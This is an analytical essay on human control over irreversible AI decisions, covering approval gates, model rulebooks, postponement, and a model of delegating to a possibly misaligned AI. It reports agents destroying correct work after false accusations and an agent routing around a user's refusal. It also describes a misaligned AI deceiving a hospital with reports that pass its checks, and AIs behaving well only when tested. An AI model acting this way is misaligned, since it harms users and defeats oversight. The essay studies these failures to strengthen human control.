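Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and built a gate, a program that intercepts an agent's actions and requests human approval for anything at R2 or above. The gate treats actions it doesn't recognise as R4 by default, so it requests approval for them, much as Plaut's learner asks for help in unfamiliar situations. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older agent, some of which included attacks. The gate would have caught all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would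 have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treats web access as a possible way to leak data.

The labels are less objective than they look. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new label matched the original in only 75 cases and was more severe in 67. These labels described ordinary software tools with documentation, and people would probably disagree more about an action with no precedent.

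Labels also apply only to what a system does, so they miss the consequences of doing nothing. Withdrawing life support would be R4 and require approval. Continuing treatment would probably not require approval, because doctors could still stop the next day. But if the patient starts to breathe unaided, doctors may lose the option of letting the patient die by withdrawing life support, and the gate would not have required anyone to approve continuing.

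### A gate on irreversible actions

The strongest result for gates comes from an experiment in which agents damaged good work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which a message falsely blamed a correct piece of work for a problem. The agents could find evidence supporting the work, but they couldn't access the system containing the fact that would settle the matter. They should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence.

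Of the 14 models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work least often, in 12.5 percent of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60 percent. In one case, an infrastructure manager blamed a valid security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate after acknowledging that no replacement was available and that removing it would cut off secure access to the site.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on two of the models, each in four software environments. The first was a written rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence before reversing finished work. The second was a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The third switched the gate on only when the agent's recent behaviour suggested it was giving in to a false accusation.

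| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89 percent |
| Written rule | 13.15 percent |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91 percent |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.82 percent |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage by about 72 percent, and it worked even on agents that had accepted the blame. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how often the gate would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* are better designed in this respect, because they penalise needless refusals.

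### Known dangers and fixed answers

All of these tests involve kinds of irreversible action that their designers already recognised. The instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) list them, telling the model to involve a human when an action is, for example, external, destructive, sensitive or costly. A model that does well has shown it can apply the list, but it may still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

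The designers also decide which answer is right. *DelegationBench* (2026) asks models whether to act, ask for approval, request a missing fact or refuse, and grades them against labels that three computer-science students gave to 156 scenarios. This is reasonable for deciding whether an agent may permanently delete a file. Three students or three specialists could also label the coma patient's case, but their majority label would only be another opinion, because nobody can score that decision.

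Asking also solves the problem in most of these tests. The user knows which Sophia Silva they mean, and the company can check whether its certificate is valid. But for the coma patient, an agent could ask at the right moment and still get an answer from someone who is guessing. The tests measure whether a system stops, which is necessary, but for a novel decision the quality of the answer matters at least as much.

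### When approval becomes routine

If a cautious builder makes the system ask about everything, people soon stop reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. In a small study of 16 users of AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away.

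*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command to run a program but not what the program would do to the user's files.

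A gate that catches more dangerous actions can make people less safe if it also overloads the reviewer with harmless ones. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. One gate sends all ten to a reviewer along with 990 harmless ones, and the tired reviewer stops 30 percent of the dangerous ones, or three. Another gate misses four dangerous actions and sends the other six with only 14 harmless ones. If the reviewer now reads carefully and stops 90 percent of those six, an average of 5.4 dangerous actions are stopped. The numbers are invented, but they show why a builder should test the gate and the reviewer together.

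*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28 percent fewer comments. They might have learned from experience that the code was good, or they might have stopped looking closely. The study's evidence favours the second explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but it doesn't rule out the first.

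Growing trust in an AI system is much harder to justify for life support than for code. Bad code often fails later, so a reviewer can learn whether their trust was justified. A doctor who approves the system's recommendation to withdraw treatment never learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Each approval feels like a success, so the doctor's confidence can grow without evidence that the system is right. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the doctor record their own judgement before seeing the system's, as experts do in structured elicitation. The doctor would then be answering what they would do themselves, which seems safer to ask given Cohen and Hutter's warning.

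*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action is recoverable and warn more strongly when it isn't. One person interviewed for the study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Builders therefore have to apply a refusal to the outcome, because blocking one command leaves the others available. If a doctor refuses an AI system's request to withdraw a ventilator, for example, the refusal should also stop the system from lowering the ventilator's settings until the patient dies.

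## Keeping the decision for people, or for a later time

An AI system can stop and ask for help only after somebody has given it a decision to make. Under three proposals, people would instead withhold the decision from the AI. They could reserve certain decisions for themselves, postpone choices that would bind everyone who comes later, or let an AI act only on what people would conclude with more knowledge and time.

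### Reserving decisions for people

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some tasks, even if they could, because those tasks call for wisdom and not just calculation. Lawmakers and companies have since written narrower versions of his rule. The European Union's data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and law enforcement without human review.

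Some of the most explicit promises governments have made to keep a decision for people concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspections.

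The two statements cover different things. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a machine to take over Petrov's job. Leaders would still decide, but based on the machine's report. The 2022 wording seems to keep a person in Petrov's role as well.

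### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. The October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, told them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones" (OpenAI, 2025). They should prefer steps that are easy to undo, and consider backing up data or doing a dry run before taking one that isn't. An agent also had to agree with its user on which goals it could pursue, what it could spend and when it had to pause, and it had to stop when a timer ran out. OpenAI warned against asking users to confirm trivial steps, because they might get into the habit of approving everything.

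In 2025, OpenAI placed its rule about side effects at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users could override it. The edition of 29 October 2026 made it a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

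Other parts of the new edition are stricter. Models must support correction and shutdown, report signs that human oversight has failed, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. They must also treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

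Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. The first priority in the summary, *Claude's new constitution*, is "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". Anthropic wants Claude to respect this even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, and says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

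Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report by THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

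All three companies put human control ahead of the model's own judgment. They differ more in what happens when caution gets in the way of a task. OpenAI lets the user relax the rule on side effects, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the downsides of pausing, and Microsoft would accept a failed task. A hospital using an agent that can adjust ventilators should find out which approach applies, because under OpenAI's current rules an instruction to "proceed without asking" may count as permission.

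These are statements of intent. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and in the tests described earlier, many AI agents failed to stop when they should have. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Claude's new constitution* worries that if developers give a system complicated values of its own, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent refuses to carry out a family's decision to withdraw treatment. The refusal would look the same whether the agent had noticed something the family missed or had been trained to prolong life in all circumstances.

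### What a list of reserved decisions misses

The rules that companies write for their models mostly govern how a model behaves once it has a task. Someone still has to decide which tasks to keep from it, and reserving decisions for people is weakest at this step. People can list ending life support or launching a missile as reserved decisions because they already know that these are grave, but a novel decision is unlikely to be on the list. For example, nobody could have reserved the decision to release an organism designed to spread by itself before anyone had thought of such an organism.

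A builder can reverse the rule, so that people keep every decision they haven't explicitly handed over. This is safer for new cases, but it brings back the problem of people approving too many requests without reading them.

For many decisions, it is also unclear which steps count as part of the decision. Suppose a hospital lets only people decide to withdraw treatment, but lets an AI system schedule tests, write summaries and suggest how long a trial period should last. If the system suggests a short trial and schedules an insensitive test, the trial will usually end with no sign of recovery, and the doctors will then withdraw treatment. To keep the decision with people in practice, the hospital also has to control the steps that largely determine it. The 2022 nuclear pledge does this by covering the actions that inform a decision.

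### Postponing choices that bind the future

Even if a decision is reserved for people, they may not be ready to make it. Some philosophers argue that nobody is ready yet to make the largest choices, such as which values a powerful AI should enforce or how people should settle other planets.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that would end or permanently cripple it. It would then begin a *long reflection*, working out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything that would settle the matter permanently. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. William MacAskill supports the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that people take a few minutes to plan an evening and months to choose a career, so a civilisation that may last millions of years could reasonably spend centuries choosing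 its future.

If civilisation could last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would take only a millionth of that time, so even a tiny improvement in the final choice would be worth the delay. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about safety in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that, for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

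This arithmetic assumes that the pause holds. If each year brings a 0.1 percent chance that somebody breaks it with an irreversible act, the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is only about 37 percent. Feasibility is central to Robin Hanson's objection in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Stopping everyone from acting would require something like a very strong world government, and Hanson doubts that people should want one. Such a government could become the permanent arrangement that the pause was meant to prevent.

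MacAskill recognises much of this. He thinks a full long reflection is unlikely to happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent, such as protections for free debate, to stop other things from becoming permanent.

People have managed more modest postponements. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and early the next year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which is still in force, set aside competing territorial claims without resolving them. Both covered a specific activity that few people urgently wanted to continue, and a pause on something profitable or militarily useful would be much harder to maintain.

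Governments have so far declined to adopt a moratorium on releasing organisms that carry gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow. In 2018, parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity considered calls for a moratorium, but agreed instead to assess the risks of each case and to seek the consent of communities that a release might affect.

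Critics also doubt that a pause can be neutral. It leaves existing borders, wealth and power in place, which suits people who dislike change better than people who think the present is unjust. Someone has to choose who takes part in the discussion, what they read and when it ends. MacAskill could fairly reply that acting now isn't neutral either, since it favours the values of whoever is powerful today. That is a good reason to prefer a pause to immediate lock-in, but it doesn't make the result of the pause impartial.

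The main doubt about reflection is whether it would lead people to agree. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different conclusions. You might reach one view after a decade of reading philosophy and another after living among strangers. You would have to use your current values to decide which of these later selves has authority. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill himself also argue against expecting most people to converge on the right moral view and act on it. They see more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

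If people's views don't converge, the case for waiting is weaker but does not disappear. After centuries of discussion, people might still hold three incompatible visions of the future but have learned that a fourth, which looked attractive at first, rests on a factual mistake. They might also find arrangements that all three groups can accept. But a pause that was supposed to end when everyone agreed might never end, so its supporters need some other condition for ending it.

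Other work aims to protect the conditions for reflection. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Paul Christiano worries that competition will force people to adopt whatever views help them win. He would like people to settle conflicts over power and resources early, by agreement, so that they can then think at their own pace. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar idea to AI. It allows that AI systems may gradually earn more autonomy, but describes granting them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much further step, to be avoided for now where possible. This is the most practical form of postponement, because a company can refrain from giving AI permanent control without first coordinating with the rest of the world.

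### Acting on what people would conclude

An AI system might be able to predict where reflection would lead, and then people would not have to wait centuries for it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B instead of the box he asked for gets him what he wants. Most people would accept this, because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside.

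Harder cases need more extrapolation, which Yudkowsky says can go wrong in three ways. *Distance* is how much explanation the present person would need to understand the conclusion. *Spread* is how unpredictable the conclusion is, because small differences along the way lead to different results. *Muddle* is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

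Christiano proposed several indirect approaches with more limited aims. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), he describes an AI that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the highest-rated one. This AI doesn't need a theory of what is good for humanity. In his later *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of imagined copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The AI would try to predict the answer this process would produce. MONA, the training method that rewards each step for an overseer's approval, applies a similar idea in practice, but it uses ratings that an overseer actually gives, whereas Christiano's proposals refer to thinking that never takes place.

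Extrapolation sounds appealing for the coma patient, who may have said little about the impaired state and may have based what they did say on a mistake about the odds of recovery. An AI could try to predict what value the patient would have given *w*, the worth of surviving in that state, after meeting survivors, learning the facts and thinking for a month. Some patient preference predictors already try to do part of this.

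The strongest objection is that nobody could tell whether the prediction was right, because the reflection never happens. In the same way, a hospital never finds out whether it was right to withdraw treatment. A system could present its own preference as the patient's considered view, and nobody could prove it wrong.

Parts of an extrapolation can still be tested. A builder could ask 200 healthy people whether they would accept a 20 percent chance of recovery with an 80 percent chance of the impaired state. The AI would then predict each person's answer after a week of reading and discussion, and the builder would ask them again when the week was over. If 20 percent change their answers, a program that always predicts no change will be right 80 percent of the time, so the AI has to do better than that. Passing would be good evidence that the AI can predict the effect of a week of reflection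 with that reading list, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a year.

Longer extrapolations also accumulate errors. Suppose an extrapolation takes ten steps, each of which the AI gets right 90 percent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the conclusion. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching the right conclusion is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A second test, which needs no later answers from anyone, is to run the extrapolation several times with the same facts and arguments in a different order each time. The builder could then check whether *w* stays on the same side of −25. As with reward models that disagree, different results would be a clear warning, but similar results would be much weaker evidence that the extrapolation is reliable.

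The affected person could also look at the conclusion and reject it, although the coma patient could not do this. Yudkowsky suggested a "last judge" who could examine the result and veto it but not change it. This helps protect against an obviously terrible result. It works less well for a strange one, because someone who has not done the thinking may reject a sound conclusion or accept a persuasive bad one.

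OpenAI now tells its models not to take this approach with users. The new Spec, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz, allows a model to point out that somebody is likely to regret an angry email, but the model must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what future society should choose. This limit is sensible because a person can correct a prediction offered as advice, but it gives less guidance for a patient who will never be able to answer.

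### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

A hospital that withholds a decision from an AI gives up whatever the AI knows that its doctors don't. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out when withholding the decision is still the better choice. In their model, a hospital decides once which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

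The hospital knows what share of its patients need treatment. It chooses some further information about them, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats, and gives it to an AI. The AI reports how that information relates to need, and the hospital treats the groups in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. The AI is either *aligned* and tells the truth, or *misaligned* and tries to do as much harm as possible. A misaligned AI still has to give a report that agrees with what the hospital knows, or the hospital would catch it.

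Checking an AI's report against known facts gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI receives a test that is positive for exactly those patients. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats the right people. A misaligned AI reports that nobody with a positive test needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the overall rate in the hospital's records, and the hospital treats the 60 percent of patients who don't need it.

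The hospital can limit the damage by giving the AI less to work with. Suppose the information separates only slightly under 20 percent of patients from the rest. A misaligned AI can get those patients treated wrongly, but it can't claim that half of the others need treatment, because that would come to more than 40 percent of all patients. The next table gives the best result with an aligned AI, the worst with a misaligned one, and the chance of misalignment at which each choice is best. (The last column treats the weight that the hospital puts on the worst case as the probability of misalignment.)

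| What the AI can separate | Best result | Worst result | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of patients from the rest | +0.4 | −0.6 | Below 33 percent |
| Just under 20 percent from the rest | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between 33 and 50 percent |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Above 50 percent |

The middle option is useful only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the hospital should trust the AI fully if it is more likely aligned than not, and otherwise not use it. Fudenberg and Liang also consider a hospital that can limit how much the information reveals. If 20 percent of patients need treatment, delegation can then be worthwhile until the chance of misalignment reaches 62.5 percent. A hospital with intermediate doubts about the AI's alignment should choose information that can prove a patient needs treatment but never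 that a patient doesn't.

We can adapt the model to the running case. Suppose the hospital has many patients like this one, 20 percent of whom would recover. Without the AI it withdraws treatment from all of them, for a value of 0. Now it gives the AI information that separates 20 percent of the patients from the rest. At best these are exactly the patients who would recover, and continuing their treatment is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 per patient in the whole group. At worst none of them would recover, and it is worth 0.2 × (−40) = −8. If *m* is the chance that the AI is misaligned, delegation is worth

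20 × (1 − *m*) − 8 × *m* = 20 − 28*m*

which is above 0 as long as *m* is below about 71 percent. It seems very odd to trust an AI that is more likely than not to be trying to do harm. The hospital can do so here because it would otherwise save nobody, and because the AI can influence the treatment of only a fifth of the patients.

The figure also assumes the best case, in which the information identifies every recovery perfectly. If an aligned AI could add only 2 instead of 20, delegation would be worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment were below 20 percent. Fudenberg and Liang's basic model assumes that, when the AI is aligned, the relationship between information and need is as helpful as possible, so its thresholds are too favorable to delegation when the information may turn out to be useless.

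The assumption that the hospital knows the true share is the hardest to satisfy for unscored decisions. In the earlier example of 100 similar patients, the records were consistent with any recovery rate between 12 and 52 percent, because nobody knew what would have happened to the 40 whose treatment stopped. Without those outcomes, the hospital can't check a misaligned AI's report against the true share. The AI could report that more than 29 percent of these patients would recover, and the hospital would continue treating everyone. If the true rate were 12 percent, this would be worth −23.2 per patient, nearly three times the loss of 8.

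Outcomes would not show how likely misalignment is either. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the AI cannot tell real tasks from tests. If it has imperfect memory and faces enough tests, a misaligned AI eventually either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. This could help with the coma patient if the builder can construct tests that have known answers and look just like the real case. Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens when an AI is only partly misaligned. That is probably the more common problem, since a system that learned from distorted records to favour withdrawal is neither truthful nor trying to hurt anyone.

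### Not deciding is also a decision

All three ways of withholding a decision can do harm by leaving the present situation in place, and that harm is easy to ignore because nobody orders it. Malaria killed about 597,000 people in 2023, according to the World Health Organization. If a gene drive in mosquitoes could safely prevent even a tenth of those deaths each year, a five-year pause would lead to about 300,000 preventable deaths.

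The objection defeats any rule that treats inaction as automatically safe. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to "default to inaction" when two root-level rules conflict, which makes sense for sending an email but not for a patient whose condition is changing. The objection doesn't rule out withholding decisions from AI in general, because giving the decision to an AI may also lead to bad results. A fair comparison weighs what the AI would do against what will happen without it. Whoever withholds a decision should therefore name the person who will make it and set a deadline. For the coma patient, that means naming a doctor and a family member before the trial period begins, but nobody has said who would end the long reflection.

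### People lack feedback too

Doctors who withdraw treatment never learn whether they were right, and no president has made enough decisions about nuclear war to become good at them. Weizenbaum's appeal to wisdom doesn't explain why their judgement should get special protection, because people who don't find out whether they decided well may become more confident without becoming wiser.

The best reply is that different people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals each have an independent 10 percent chance of adopting a bad policy on withdrawal. On average, ten will adopt one, and patients in the other 90 will be spared. If all 100 rely on one AI system that has a 10 percent chance of making the same mistake, the expected number with a bad policy is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 have one. Real hospitals copy each other, so their errors are partly shared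 too.

Researchers also learn from differences between hospitals. The follow-up study that found no unexpected late recovery was possible only because some doctors and families had continued treatment despite poor findings. If hospitals delegated these decisions to an AI that was slightly more accurate than the average doctor, researchers might learn less, because the AI would remove this variation. A hospital that does delegate can reduce this loss by letting families depart from the AI's recommendation and recording the outcomes.

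Another reply is that some decisions belong to particular people, whether or not they are good at making them. This also counts against letting a preference predictor decide alone. The argument is convincing when the patient or family bears the consequences, but less so for a president whose decision affects millions of people in other countries.

### Deciding in name only

Even when a person keeps the decision, they may simply adopt the AI's recommendation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

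| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

Experience helped, but wrong advice still misled the most experienced group in many cases. All these radiologists were formally in charge of their decisions. They also worked in a field where later tests often reveal mistakes, so they had a better chance to learn when to distrust advice than a doctor deciding about life support.

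In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works. By this standard, a hospital that reserves a decision for doctors would need evidence that they notice bad recommendations, as well as a rule that a doctor must sign off.

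A hospital can use practice cases to test whether its doctors catch a system's mistakes. It could give them past records of patients whose treatment continued, attach sound recommendations to some and deliberately wrong ones to others, and count how many of each the doctors accept. If they reject 18 of 20 wrong recommendations and accept 76 of 80 sound ones, their approval is good evidence that a recommendation is sound. If they accept 19 of every 20 whether or not the recommendation is sound, the system is making the decision. The doctors should not know which records are practice, and nobody should act on the wrong recommendations.

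Extrapolation and postponement can both fail because the AI influences what people conclude. People who spend a long reflection consulting the same AI about what to value may agree because the AI steered them to the same view. An AI that predicts their considered judgement could also make its prediction come true by choosing which arguments they hear. Before treating such agreement as their own conclusion, people would need to have some groups reflect without the AI, or with systems from different developers, and then compare the groups' conclusions.
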